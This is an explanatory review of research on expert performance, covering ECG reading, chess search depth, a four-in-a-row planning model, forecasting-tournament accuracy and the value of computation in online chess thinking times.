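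*Tracing Visual Expertise in ECG Interpretation* (Bortolotti, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) recorded the eye movements of two expert cardiologists and six residents as they read nine ECGs. The experts averaged 68 fixations and 108 seconds per ECG, compared with 144 fixations and 205 seconds for the residents. They were also more accurate, and their pupils widened less, which suggests less mental effort. Two experts are too few to support a general conclusion, and some measurements are inconsistent. At the reported average of 3.9 seconds per fixation, 68 fixations would take more than four minutes, over twice the experts' average reading time.

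### Hard cases

Recognition is least useful when a case is rare or resembles something more common. In *LCS*, Feltovich, Johnson and colleagues tested 12 people, from students to specialists with 20 years' experience, on four real cases of heart disease in children. In one case, the heart sounds were typical of a hole between the upper chambers of the heart, a common defect, but the child had a rarer condition that produces the same sounds. A doctor who recognized the common defect and stopped there would be wrong. Feltovich and colleagues proposed that experts know which diseases resemble one another, so they have specific alternatives to consider when a later finding does not fit. This can lead them to consider more hypotheses than a novice who knows only the textbook case. Performance differed consistently with experience, though each level had only four people.

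Experts may also return to reasoning about the causes of disease, which they normally leave unstated. In a 1994 study by Norman and colleagues, kidney specialists working on very difficult cases used far more basic science in their explanations than novices did and were much more successful. Some studies have also found that kidney specialists remember laboratory results better than novices do, unlike experts in most other areas of medicine. Kidney specialists often have to work out how several abnormal results affect one another, so more of the data matters.

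According to Norman, experts rely on similarity to earlier cases for common problems and on a wide range of scientific and practical knowledge for rare and complex ones. They must therefore notice when a case only looks familiar, but Norman found no clear evidence of how they do this.

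## The search view: stronger players look further ahead

On the search view, strong players choose better moves largely because they follow the consequences of each move further. Dennis Holding, the psychologist who thought de Groot's sample was too small, argued for this view in *The Psychology of Chess Skill* (1985). In his theory, called SEEK (search, evaluation and knowledge), players work through possible continuations and judge the resulting positions, using their general knowledge of chess to guide both steps.

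Looking slightly further ahead than the opponent can decide a game. If a combination wins a piece on the fifth ply, a player who stops at the fourth will miss it. Gobet suggests that regularly seeing a little further than the opponent may matter more than occasionally calculating very deeply, because it prevents more mistakes. If so, small differences in average depth could produce large differences in results.

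### From club players to grandmasters

Holding also objected to de Groot's choice of players. Most of de Groot's analyses compared grandmasters with experts, who are about 600 Elo points above the average player according to *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge* (Chassy and Gobet, 2011). If search deepens as players improve and then levels off near expert strength, this comparison would miss the change. Chassy and Gobet report that later studies with weaker players consistently found that stronger players search more.

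In 1981, Neil Charness gave players rated from 1284 to 2004 up to 10 minutes to choose a move. Average search depth rose by about half a ply for every 200 Elo points, nearly two plies across the whole range. His best players were only about as strong as de Groot's experts, so the two studies cover different parts of the scale. Charness proposed that depth stops increasing at high levels of skill, possibly because strong players come to search in much the same way.

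In Gobet's Swiss sample, where depth rose with rating at a similar rate, players who searched deeper tended to choose better moves. Average depth alone accounted for about 19 per cent of the variation in move quality. Among players who took equally long and re-examined moves equally often, each extra ply of average depth was associated with about 0.3 more points on the 0-to-5 scale of move quality.

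After following one line, the masters in this sample went straight back to the same first move 4.9 times on average, compared with 1.7 times for class B players. Class A players more often jumped to a different move and returned later. The masters considered few first moves but examined them thoroughly.

### Harder positions

Above master level, the evidence is less consistent. In Saariluoma's experiment, the international master and the grandmaster examined fewer positions than the masters and looked less far ahead, an average of 3.6 moves against 5.1. The test positions were tactical, and players had 10 minutes for each.

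One explanation is that the positions were too easy for the best players. De Groot's position A may also have been too easy. A grandmaster has little reason to look more than nine plies ahead in it because, according to Gobet, a player who can judge the final positions correctly needs to look no further than that in any variation to see that White is winning.

Campitelli and Gobet (2004) therefore gave players complex positions. The stronger players searched deeper and faster and examined more positions. The figures for strong masters were much higher than in earlier studies, sometimes ten times as high. Ten times the Swiss masters' average would be nearly 600 positions, far more than the 100 that Simon and his colleagues regarded as a typical upper limit.

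Campitelli and Gobet concluded that earlier research had vastly underestimated how much experts can search. In other tests, including one that allowed at most 10 seconds per decision, their players behaved much like those in earlier studies, so the result is unlikely to come from an unusual group of players. Campitelli and Gobet think experts rely mostly on recognition when a position is simple or time is short, and search extensively when a position is complex and they have time. A grandmaster who searches less than a master may have found the answer sooner.

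The size of the increase is uncertain. Campitelli measured depth, speed and number of positions in four players for his doctoral thesis, *Cognitive and neuronal bases of expertise* (2003). If the 2004 article draws on those sessions, its estimate of how search grows with skill is based on very few people. Players may also have changed over time. *Expertise in complex decision making* reports that both its stronger and weaker players searched substantially faster than players in previous studies.

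### Four-in-a-row

Think-aloud studies miss whatever players leave unsaid. Researchers can instead infer search from the moves people make, but this requires a model that predicts individual players' choices, and such models have proved difficult to build for chess. The planning tasks psychologists usually model are so simple that they limit how far anyone can look ahead. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) used a game of intermediate complexity.

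Two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board. The first to get four in a row horizontally, vertically or diagonally wins. The rules are almost as simple as those of noughts and crosses, but the game has about 1.2 × 10<sup>16</sup> unfinished positions.

The model of a player has two parts, a quick way to judge a position and a method of looking ahead. It judges a position by how close each side's pieces are to the centre and by how many useful patterns each side has. The patterns are two connected pieces, two separated pieces, three in a row and four in a row. In its basic form, the value of a position is

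V = Σ w<sub>i</sub>(a<sub>i</sub> − b<sub>i</sub>)

where a<sub>i</sub> is the player's score on feature i, b<sub>i</sub> is the opponent's score on the same feature, and w<sub>i</sub> is the weight the player gives it. The model also adjusts the weights of the patterns according to whose turn it is. Three in a row wins at once for the side to move, but the other side's three in a row is only a threat that the mover can block.

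The model looks ahead by best-first search, which always extends the line that currently looks best. Suppose Black has two candidate moves, worth 2.3 and 1.8. The model extends the first by adding White's replies, which lead to positions worth 0.3, 4.8 and 5.2 to Black. White will pick the reply that is worst for Black, so the value of Black's first move falls to 0.3. The second move now looks better, so the model extends it next. After each step, the search has a fixed chance of stopping. When it stops, the model plays the move with the highest value.

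The model can also make human-like mistakes. It discards moves that look much worse than the best alternative, a shortcut called pruning, so it can miss a win that starts with an unpromising move. Each time it chooses a move, it also selects some patterns at random, such as a particular three in a row, and ignores them throughout the search. Van Opheusden and colleagues interpret these omissions as lapses of attention. Random variation in the values and an occasional random move account for other inconsistencies.

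### Inferring planning depth from moves

The model has ten adjustable numbers, including the feature weights, the pruning threshold, the chance of stopping and the chance of missing a feature. For each person, a computer looks for the values that make that person's moves most likely. Planning depth is the length of the fitted model's highest-rated line when it stops searching, averaged over 5,482 positions from games between people. Each side's move counts as one, like a ply in chess. The estimate depends mainly on the chance of stopping, since a player who seldom stops early looks further ahead.

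Researchers can estimate how far ahead a player searches from the player's moves, because shallow and deep search sometimes lead to different choices. In one position, the move that looks best without search loses, while another move leads to a draw, but only through a forced sequence of ten moves. A player who often finds moves like the second one will have a high estimated planning depth.

The model correctly predicted about 41 per cent of the moves of 40 players in positions that were not used to fit it. It also predicted some of the variation in people's thinking time, with an average correlation of 0.35. In a separate eye-tracking experiment with ten people, the average correlation between the squares the model examined and the squares people looked at was 0.54.

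### The effects of practice and time

Thirty people then played against computer opponents over five sessions, for about three and a half hours in all. Their ratings rose by about 90 Elo points. By the usual Elo formula, a player who improved that much would score about 63 per cent against their earlier self.

Van Opheusden and colleagues attributed 36 points of the gain to deeper planning and 46 to fewer missed features. The players became slightly worse at evaluating positions, which reduced the gain by about 7 points. Evaluation quality is how closely the values from a person's feature weights match the result under perfect play. The three effects add up to 75 points, which leaves about 15 points of the gain unexplained, although the total is uncertain by 26 points in either direction.

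Players also moved slightly faster in the later sessions, so if the depth estimates are right, practice let them plan further ahead in less time and with less effort.

To see whether people learn the same way outside the laboratory, van Opheusden and colleagues analysed 1,000 randomly chosen users of a mobile app who had played at least 100 games. In another experiment, 30 people played with a limit of 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move, set at random for each game. The table gives approximate changes based on the fitted trends.

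| Measure | Laboratory practice, first to fifth session | App practice, first 20 to last 20 of 100 games | Time limit, 5 to 20 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playing strength, Elo points | +90 | +90 | −30 (not significant) |
| Planning depth, moves | +1.0 | +0.9 | +0.6 |
| Chance of missing a feature, percentage points | −5 | −2 | +4 |
| Evaluation quality, correlation with true value | −0.03 | +0.05 | +0.01 (not significant) |

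The app users also learned to plan further ahead without playing more slowly. Unlike the laboratory players, they got better at evaluating positions, probably because they had more to learn. Their evaluation quality was 0.48 in the first 20 games, compared with 0.53 in the first laboratory session. Gobet's suggestion that chess players learn moves first and judgments later doesn't fit these users, whose planning depth and judgment improved together. But learning the value of three in a row is much easier than learning to judge a chess position.

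With a longer time limit, people looked further ahead but did not play better. According to the model, they also missed more features at the 20-second limit, which cancelled the benefit of deeper search. This explanation is tentative, because the model can only account for deeper search without better play through some other weakness, and it is unclear why people would pay less attention when they have more time. They also used only a fraction of the time available, so the experiment provides little evidence about long deliberation.

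Still, the experiment is evidence against treating planning depth as a measure of decision quality. Practice and extra time both increased depth, but only practice reduced the number of missed features and made people stronger players.

### Is the extra depth an artefact?

The fitted model estimates that most people plan four to six moves ahead, which is more than players report and more than earlier studies found. One reason is that the model stops searching at random, so it often continues after its choice has settled, while people are better at recognizing when to stop. When van Opheusden and colleagues added a rule that ends the search once the choice is unlikely to change, the estimated depths fell. Depth still increased with expertise across a range of stopping thresholds, so this increase is more trustworthy than the absolute depths. The later moves in a line are also less definite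 than the first few, because random errors in the values accumulate.

The result doesn't depend on one version of the model. Van Opheusden and colleagues tried 22 alternatives, with different rules for searching, pruning and overlooking features. Stronger players had greater planning depth and missed fewer features in every version where they could calculate these measures.

More seriously, players may use patterns the model doesn't include. An experienced player might have learned that a certain arrangement of pieces usually leads to a win several moves later. The player could then choose the right move by recognizing the arrangement, but the choice would raise the model's estimate of how deeply the player searches. The link between strength and depth also holds in one of the alternative models, which adds a set of three-piece patterns. Van Opheusden and colleagues acknowledge that they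 cannot rule out every such pattern, but they have no evidence that adding more would change the main result.

Eye movements provide more direct evidence of search. People looked at squares that were part of the model's preferred line, even when those squares were up to seven moves ahead, so they probably did not choose moves only by recognizing the current position. But the experiment did not follow players as they improved, so it cannot confirm that practice made them look further ahead.

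### Recognition during search

Practice may deepen search by improving recognition. Van Opheusden and colleagues showed positions for 10 seconds to 19 people who had completed the practice sessions and 19 who had never played, then asked them to reconstruct each one. The practised players left out fewer pieces and got fewer colours wrong. In one position, 84 per cent of them reproduced a three-in-a-row, compared with 42 per cent of the newcomers. The practised players took longer overall, so some of their accuracy may have come from taking more care, but they reproduced the features that matter in the game more accurately even in the same amount of time.

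Van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that players who perceive these features more clearly can evaluate more positions per second and therefore plan further ahead. If so, recognition and search are compatible explanations of the improvement, because better recognition lets players search more.

In *Pattern Recognition Makes Search Possible*, Gobet and Simon (1998) had already made a similar argument about chess. Holding had assumed that recognition supplies only the first move of a line, but they replied that in Chase and Simon's account it supplies the later moves too. Gobet's 1997 formal model likewise predicts that strong players can search deeper, even if they seldom need to. Gobet and Simon also objected that Holding's theory did not explain how a player knows which lines are worth searching.

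A 1982 experiment by Holding and Reynolds shows how hard it is to separate search from recognition. They presented random chess positions to players ranging from novices to experts. The stronger players remembered the positions no better than the weaker ones, but were better at searching for the best move. Random positions contain few familiar patterns, so this looks like evidence for an ability to search that does not depend on recognition. Gobet and Simon objected that a memory test on the starting position cannot measure recognition in the positions players later imagine as they search.

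Research on chess openings is harder to reconcile with Holding's emphasis on general knowledge. Chassy and Gobet describe a study by Bilalić and colleagues in which players did much better on problems from openings they specialized in than on problems from other openings. The difference was equivalent to about 200 Elo points, enough to reduce a grandmaster to master level. A general ability to look ahead should work equally well in any opening, so much of the skill must come from knowledge of particular situations, as it does for doctors who diagnose one disease well and another badly.

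Memorized openings can also make search unnecessary. Chassy and Gobet estimate from 76,562 games played in 2008 that masters know about 100,000 opening moves by heart. They describe this knowledge as compiled search because the moves come from decades of analysis by other players, which a master doesn't have to repeat.

In *Searching for answers*, Gobet and Waters (2023) accept that four-in-a-row players searched deeper as they improved, and describe the game as relatively simple. Its simplicity probably favours the search view, since players can judge a position from a few features and have little time to learn thousands of patterns in a few hours of play. Van Opheusden and colleagues expect expertise to improve search and attention in more complex games too. But they think chess and Go experts also rely on less obvious features, which players can learn only through long experience or explicit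 teaching.

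## Accurate forecasters: more information and frequent small revisions

Outside games, forecasting provides the strongest evidence that better performers gather more information, although part of their advantage comes from weighing it better. Unlike board game players, who can see every piece, someone forecasting whether a government will fall has to find the relevant facts, and new ones keep arriving until the question is settled.

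### The tournaments of 2011 to 2015

Most of the evidence comes from a forecasting competition funded from 2011 to 2015 by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a research agency of the US intelligence services. Schoemaker and Tetlock (2016), in *Superforecasting*, report that the competition recruited more than 25,000 forecasters, who made well over a million predictions. Five academic teams competed, and the Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won. Its volunteers gave probabilities for events such as Serbia becoming a candidate for European Union membership by the end of 2011. They could revise a forecast as often as they liked until the question closed.

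IARPA judged accuracy by the Brier score. For each possible outcome, it takes the gap between the forecast probability and what happened (1 for the outcome that occurred and 0 for the others), squares it and adds up the results. A forecaster who gives an event a 75 per cent chance scores

(1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125 if it happens

(0 − 0.75)² + (1 − 0.25)² = 1.125 if it does not.

Scores range from 0 (best) to 2 (worst), and a forecaster who always answers 50 per cent to yes-or-no questions scores 0.5. Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they really believe.

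At the end of each year, the project named its most accurate 2 per cent "superforecasters" and invited them to work together in elite teams the next year. They stayed highly accurate two years in a row, according to *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, a 2015 article by Mellers, Stone, Murray and colleagues. Some of them must have been lucky as well as skilled, and luck doesn't usually last, so their scores should have moved back towards the average, an effect known as regression to the mean. Working in elite teams may have made up for the luck they lost. The article concludes that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created".

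Skill is easier to isolate in forecasters who worked alone. In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) randomly split each forecaster's questions into two halves and found a correlation of 0.75 between accuracy scores on the two. At that correlation, someone two standard deviations better than average on one half should be about 1.5 standard deviations better on the other, so most of the lead is skill.

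### What accurate forecasters had in common

Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, looked for traits and habits that predicted accuracy among 743 people who forecast in both of the first two years. They excluded the superforecasters, whose experience had been very different, but including them did not change the results. The table gives correlations with accuracy, so a positive number means that higher scores went with better forecasts.

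| Characteristic | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Forecasts made per question | 0.49 |
| Time spent on a question before forecasting | 0.30 |
| Working in a team | 0.30 |
| Cognitive ability, from several reasoning tests | 0.22 |
| Political knowledge | 0.22 |
| Training in probability | 0.17 |
| Open-mindedness, from a questionnaire | 0.10 |
| Number of questions attempted | −0.07 (not significant) |

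How often forecasters returned to the same question predicted their accuracy better than any test score did. The number of forecasts per question and the time spent before forecasting together accounted for about 29 per cent of the variation in accuracy, compared with about 10 per cent for ability, knowledge and open-mindedness. Forecasters who attempted more questions were not more accurate, so general enthusiasm for the tournament is not enough to explain the result.

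These figures probably understate how much cognitive ability matters in the wider population. The volunteers all had a degree or were close to one, and on a short test of resisting tempting wrong answers they scored about as well as students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The correlation between their accuracy and their scores on a visual pattern-completion test fell from 0.22 on the first 50 questions to 0.10 on the last 50, perhaps because practice made up for some of the differences in ability.

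### How often and how far people revise

Atanasov and colleagues studied 515 people who worked alone and had revised their forecasts on at least ten questions. They measured the frequency of each person's forecasts and the size of the revisions. Suppose someone starts at 25 per cent, later enters 25 per cent again, then moves to 45 and finally to 9. The frequency is three, because it includes the first forecast and the two revisions but not the repeated forecast, which counts separately as a confirmation. The revisions are 20 and 36 percentage points, so their average size is 28 points.

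The average person made two forecasts per question and revised by 20 points. Atanasov and colleagues measured these habits on half of each person's questions and used them to predict accuracy on the other half. An untrained forecaster with average habits has a predicted Brier score of 0.36. The score improves to 0.33 with 2.8 forecasts per question and worsens to 0.39 with 1.1. Revising by 10 points instead of 31 improves the predicted score by the same 0.06. People who often confirmed their old forecasts did slightly worse than others who revised as often and by similar amounts.

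Superforecasters made 5.1 forecasts per question and revised by 11 points on average. Among superforecasters, those who made smaller revisions were still more accurate, but the link between accuracy and frequent revision was weaker and no longer statistically significant. Perhaps a sixth forecast on a question improves accuracy less than a second one does.

People who revised their forecasts often and people who made small revisions gained their advantage in different ways. Those who revised often were no more accurate than others on their first forecasts, but were much more accurate on their last. They logged in more, clicked on more of the project's news links, knew more about politics and were more open-minded. Those who made small revisions were more accurate from the start. They scored higher on reasoning tests, but clicked on no more news links than others and logged in less often.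 The click data cover only two of the four years and miss everything people read elsewhere, so they are a rough measure of how much information people gathered.

Mellers and colleagues found that people who scored higher on cognitive ability tests revised more often, as measured by forecasts per question, while Atanasov and colleagues found no such link. The results may differ because Atanasov and colleagues compared people whose revisions were similar in size and excluded those in teams.

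### One large revision or several small ones

An invented example shows how both habits can improve the score. A minister has a 20 per cent chance of resigning within 100 days, or odds of 1 to 4. On days 20, 40, 60 and 80, a news report appears that doubles the odds of a resignation, so the probability rises to 33, 50, 67 and finally 80 per cent.

One forecaster revises after every report. Another ignores the question until day 80 and then catches up all at once. An early researcher finds out on the first day what the first three reports will reveal, and so starts at 67 per cent. The project scored the current forecast every day and averaged the daily scores, which gives these results:

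| Forecaster | Average revision, points | Score if the minister resigns | Score if the minister stays | Expected score at an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revises after every report | 15 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Revises once, on day 80 | 60 | 1.04 | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| Early researcher | 13 | 0.19 | 0.97 | 0.35 |

The regular reviser and the late reviser start and finish with the same forecasts, but the late reviser keeps an outdated number for 60 days. If the minister stays, the late reviser gets the better score by luck. The early researcher makes only one small revision because the first forecast already reflected most of the information. Small revisions here are a sign of good forecasting rather than the cause of it. Someone who began at 20 per cent and moved only to 33 after seeing all four reports would also have made one small revision, but the forecast would be poor.

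### Less bias, more information or less noise

A forecaster can improve by gathering better information or by making fewer errors with the same information. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) divides gains in accuracy into those from less bias, more information and less noise. Bias is a systematic tendency to give probabilities that are too high or too low. Information is the part of a forecast's variation that correlates with the outcome, and noise is the remaining variation.

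They illustrate this with the chance of getting two heads from two tosses of a fair coin. Someone who knows nothing more should say 25 per cent, which gives an average Brier score of 0.375. Someone who learns the result of the first toss says 50 per cent after a head and 0 after a tail, and the average score improves to 0.25. Someone with a bias, who wrongly believes the coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, says 36 per cent if they have no other information and averages 0.40. Someone who hears about an unrelated toss and mistakes it for the first one also says 50 or 0, but the variation is noise and the average score is 0.50, which is worse than knowing nothing about either toss.

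In the full model, an event happens if the sum of all the signals relevant to it, Z\*, is above zero. A forecaster has an imperfect impression of that sum, Z. The three parts are then

bias = E[Z] − E[Z\*]

information = cov(Z, Z\*)

noise = var(Z) − cov(Z, Z\*)

where cov measures how much two quantities vary together and var how much one varies in total. The scale is set so that perfect foresight has an information value of 1. Satopää and colleagues estimated these quantities for whole groups of forecasters, using predictions made 30 days before each question was resolved. Because the three parts affect one another, they averaged the contribution of each over all the orders in which the changes could be made. The table shows the estimated improvement in the Brier score and the share of it due to each part.

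| Comparison | Improvement in Brier score | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained and untrained people, working alone | 7% | 11% | 0% | 89% |
| Teams and individuals, all trained | 18% | 34% | 21% | 45% |
| Superforecasters and ordinary trained teams | 33% | 30% | 19% | 51% |
| Superforecasters and untrained people working alone | 47% | 32% | 17% | 50% |

Satopää and colleagues conclude that superforecasters owe their accuracy more to avoiding random error, or noise, than to reading the news unusually perceptively. Lower noise made the largest contribution in every comparison. Superforecasters also used more information, with an estimated value of 0.60 compared with 0.32 for untrained people working alone, but their noise was only about a quarter as large. The contribution of bias is less certain, because there is a 10 per cent chance that superforecasters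 were no less biased than the untrained group, and a 27 per cent chance that they were no less biased than trained teams.

Gathering more information could still have been important despite the small share attributed to information. A forecaster who reads five articles and averages them will make less random error than one who relies on a single article and can be misled by its peculiarities. The model would count at least part of that benefit as less noise. Similarly, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that simple averaging of different people's forecasts works almost entirely by reducing noise.

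### Does revising make people accurate?

Revising often might improve forecasts, or able and engaged people might simply do both: revise often and forecast well. The project randomly assigned people to training and to teams, so its experiments can partly separate these explanations. The training took about an hour and taught people to start from base rates (how often similar events have happened before), combine several sources and update on new evidence. It improved accuracy by about 8 to 10 per cent over each season.

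Trained forecasters working alone also made revisions that were 12 per cent smaller than untrained ones did. They revised 15 per cent more often, though this difference could be due to chance. Atanasov and colleagues estimated that smaller revisions accounted for 29 per cent of the benefit of training and more frequent ones for 17 per cent, though the interval for the second figure includes zero. These estimates are weaker evidence than the effect of training itself, because nobody was randomly assigned to revise more often or by less. Starting from base rates could have made the first forecasts more accurate, so that they needed less revision.

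Atanasov and colleagues tested how accurate people would have been with the same first forecasts but smaller or larger revisions. Shrinking every revision by up to 30 per cent made the final forecasts as much as 4 per cent worse. Enlarging them by 20 to 30 per cent made the final forecasts 0.3 per cent better. Most people revised slightly too little, including many of those who made small revisions, so telling forecasters to make smaller revisions would probably harm their accuracy.

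Revising often is more likely to help in itself. People who revised often had no advantage at the start, so being better at judging new questions cannot explain why they finished ahead. Their later forecasts also tend to come sooner, when less is known, and they were still more accurate after Atanasov and colleagues accounted for timing. But frequent revisers also read more news, and no experiment has separated the effect of reading from that of revising. Returning to a question is not enough, since people who logged in often were also more likely to confirm their old forecasts.

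Random assignment to teams comes closer to testing the effect of more information. Teams of about 15 people shared articles and questioned each other's reasoning. They were more accurate than people working alone, spent longer on each question and revised their forecasts slightly more often. Members could also learn from articles that others had found, which gave them more information without a matching increase in effort. In the model of Satopää and colleagues, working in teams increased information and reduced noise, whereas training people who worked alone added no information. The Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters* notes that members of the elite teams were especially likely to share news and ask each other questions. Team members were also answerable to one another and received advice on avoiding groupthink, so shared information is only one possible reason for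 their success.

Recent work on identifying good forecasters gives more weight to how people use evidence. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* (Himmelstein, Zhu, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) describes a one-hour test that includes real forecasting questions and reasoning tasks, and explains 75 per cent of the variation in people's accuracy across a wide range of events. Sensitivity to base rates and skill at updating probabilities predicted accuracy even among people with similar general intelligence. *Telling the Future*, a newsletter by a participant in the Good Judgment Project, reports that in an earlier version the reasoning tasks alone explained about 40 per cent of the variation. Following the news gives no advantage on these tasks, so much of forecasting skill must come from weighing evidence.

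The test was better at picking out the worst forecasters than the best, and about a third of the superforecasters who took it scored below the top quarter. Superforecasters may stand out partly because they are willing to keep following a question for months, which an hour-long test cannot measure.

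## The allocation view: thinking where it pays

A forecaster who returns to one question every day has less time for the others, and a chess player who spends five minutes on a move has five minutes less for the rest of the game. On the allocation view, skill lies partly in spending limited time on the decisions that further thought is likely to improve. A skilled player may therefore search more than a beginner in one position and less in the next, so an average over a few positions could show skilled players searching either more or less than beginners.

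The idea comes from artificial intelligence, where a program needs a rule for how long to calculate before it acts. The mathematician I. J. Good suggested treating this as a decision problem more than 20 years before Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald set out the theory of rational metareasoning in 1991. In that theory, each step of thought is an action worth taking only if the expected improvement in the decision outweighs the time and computation it uses. Psychologists later applied the approach to people. In *Resource-rational analysis*, Lieder and Griffiths (2020) drew this work together and proposed the rational use of limited mental resources as a unifying principle for explaining how people think.

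The theory predicts only that people will behave roughly as if they had done these calculations, perhaps because they follow simple rules they have learned from experience.

### The value of computation

The value of computation is the expected improvement in a decision from thinking further, before subtracting the time and effort that thinking takes. Suppose a chess player favours a move that gives a 0.60 chance of winning. Another move looks slightly worse, at 0.55, but the player has not examined it closely. The player's uncertainty about its true value, X, follows a normal distribution centred on 0.55 with standard deviation σ.

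If the player checks the rival and X turns out to be below 0.60, the player keeps the first move and has gained nothing. If X is above 0.60, the player switches and gains the difference. The value of checking is the average gain over all the values X might have:

value = E[max(X − 0.60, 0)] = σ[φ(z) − z(1 − Φ(z))], with z = (0.60 − 0.55)/σ

φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at z, and Φ(z) is the share of the area under the curve to the left of z. The expression after the first equals sign is the one in McCall's stopping rule, with the favoured move replacing the offer in hand.

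If σ is 0.10, then z is 0.5 and the value is 0.10 × (0.352 − 0.5 × 0.309), or about 0.020. If σ is 0.02, then z is 2.5 and the value is about 0.00004, roughly 500 times smaller. In the first case, the rival has a 31 per cent chance of being the better move, and when it is better, its average advantage is 0.064. In the second, it has a 0.6 per cent chance, and the average advantage is 0.006. If checking uses enough clock time to lower the player's winning chances by 0.005, it is worth doing in the first case but not in the second.

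The same formula gives the value of checking rivals that look better or worse than this one:

| Rival's estimated value | Value of checking if σ = 0.02 | Value of checking if σ = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.008 | 0.040 |
| 0.55 | 0.00004 | 0.020 |
| 0.45 | practically 0 | 0.003 |

Thinking helps most when two options are close in value and the player is very unsure about at least one of them. A player who knows that two moves are almost equally good gains little from more thought, because picking the worse one loses little. Sometimes the favourite is the move to check. If the rival is known to be worth 0.55 and the favourite's value has a standard deviation of 0.10, checking the favourite is also worth 0.020, since the player would switch if it turned out to be worth less than 0.55.

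The allocation view predicts that experts' thinking time will follow the value of thinking more closely than beginners' does. It makes no general prediction about whether experts think for longer, because skill can lengthen or shorten thinking, as it did with search in the stopping example.

### Thinking time in 12.5 million chess games

Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, tested this prediction on 12.5 million games played in 2019 on Lichess, an online chess site that records how long each player takes over each move. The games came from 11 time controls, which set players' starting time and the seconds they gain after each move. The fastest gave each player one minute for the whole game, and the slowest gave 30 minutes plus 20 seconds a move. Russek and colleagues left out the first 14 plies of each game,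 when many players follow openings prepared in advance, and everything after the 75th.

To estimate the benefit of thinking in a position, they ran the chess engine Stockfish twice. A depth-1 search, which looks only at the position after each possible move, stood in for a player's choice without planning. A depth-15 search, at which Stockfish plays above grandmaster level, stood in for the truth. The benefit is

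ΔU = U(deep choice) − U(shallow choice)

where U is the chance of winning according to the deep search, ignoring the clock. If both searches pick the same move, the benefit is zero. In one of their examples, the shallow search has Black's queen take a pawn. The deeper search shows that White can then sacrifice a rook and force checkmate, and that Black should offer to exchange queens instead. Thinking in that position saves the game.

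In all 11 time controls, players thought longer where the benefit was higher. As the benefit rose from 0 to 0.4, the average time per move rose by about 0.67 seconds in one-minute games and 6.7 seconds in ten-minute games, or about 1 per cent of the starting time in each. The first increases in benefit added more time than later ones.

Thinking time and benefit were more closely linked in stronger players, again in every time control. Russek and colleagues call this increase robust but modest. Within a single player's game, the correlation between thinking time and benefit was only about 0.1 to 0.2, so most of the variation in how long people think has other causes. Players started with more than ten minutes in fewer than 1 per cent of the games, so the results are little evidence of how grandmasters divide up the hours of a tournament game.

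The difference between strong and weak players could have been an artefact of the engine. If a depth-1 search resembles strong players' first impressions more than weak players', it measures the benefit of thinking more accurately for strong players. Their thinking times would then seem to follow that benefit more closely even if they were no better at allocating time. Russek and colleagues therefore replaced the depth-1 choice with the move predicted by a model trained to imitate lower-rated players. This baseline should, if anything, suit weaker players better, but the link between thinking time and the benefit of thinking was still stronger among stronger players.

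### Thinking before knowing whether it will help

A player cannot know the result of a deep search before making it, so they could not use the benefit measured this way to decide how long to think. Russek and colleagues also calculated an expected benefit, much as in the two-move example but with five candidates. They modelled each candidate's value as a normal curve centred on its shallow estimate, with a standard deviation equal to the gap between its shallow and deep estimates.

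This expected benefit predicted thinking time better than the actual benefit did. The difference is clearest in positions where the deep search confirmed the shallow choice, so thinking changed nothing. Players still took longer over these positions when the expected benefit was high. In one endgame, the shallow search rates one king move slightly above the others, and the deep search shows that it is the only move that stops White's plan. A player who thinks and then plays the king move has not wasted the time, because the other moves might have turned out better. The calculation does assume players know something they would not, because it uses the deep search to estimate how uncertain they are.

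Players may think longer when thinking is more useful without judging in advance how much thought a position deserves. They might look at the obvious move, notice a problem with it and keep thinking until they solve it. Russek and colleagues expect real planning to proceed in steps, with each partial result affecting whether the player continues, but their data do not show which process players use.

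### When the expert already knows

Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring resource-rational planning under time pressure in online chess*, compared two positions that each came up more than 12,000 times on Lichess. In the first, the deep and shallow searches chose the same move. In the second, the deep search found a move that raised the chance of winning by about 0.15. Players with more time on the clock thought for longer in both positions, but the increase was much steeper in the second, where thinking could help. They also chose better moves only in the second position, and the improvement soon levelled off.

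Stronger players thought for less time than weaker ones in both positions and chose better moves. In the position where thought could help, when players had more time, the weaker ones increased their thinking time the most and their moves improved the most. The stronger players already chose well in the fastest games.

This can be reconciled with the finding that strong players' time follows the benefit more closely, because the measured benefit of 0.15 is the same for everyone, while the real benefit depends on the player. Somebody who sees the right move at once gains almost nothing by thinking further. Using the same measure for everyone therefore overstates the benefit of thinking for strong players in such positions, and might hide part of their skill at allocating time. Two positions are too few to tell how often this happens. Players also choose their own time controls, so those who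 prefer slow games may differ in other ways from those who prefer fast ones.

Campitelli and Gobet's experts fit the same pattern, searching little in simple positions and a great deal in complex ones. Recognition can leave almost nothing to gain from thinking in one position and a lot to gain in another.

### Planning a route one click at a time

A chess clock records how long people think but not what they think about. Psychologists have made the individual steps of thinking visible with a game in which people have to uncover information before they can use it. In the first of four experiments, 95 people moved a cartoon spider three steps through a web. Each spot on the web hid a gain or loss of 5 or 10 points. Players could click on a spot to reveal its value, starting with those nearest the spider, but each click made them wait three seconds. They could stop clicking and move at any time.

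This game is simple enough for a computer to work out the optimal policy, which specifies what to click next and when to stop, given everything revealed so far. The policy maximizes the expected points from the chosen route minus a fixed penalty for each click. Players averaged 0.92 points less than the optimal policy would have earned with the same number of clicks, and 4.94 points more than random clicking would have. Like the optimal policy, they mostly explored the route that currently looked best, with 82 per cent of their clicks on it, compared with 52 per cent under random clicking.

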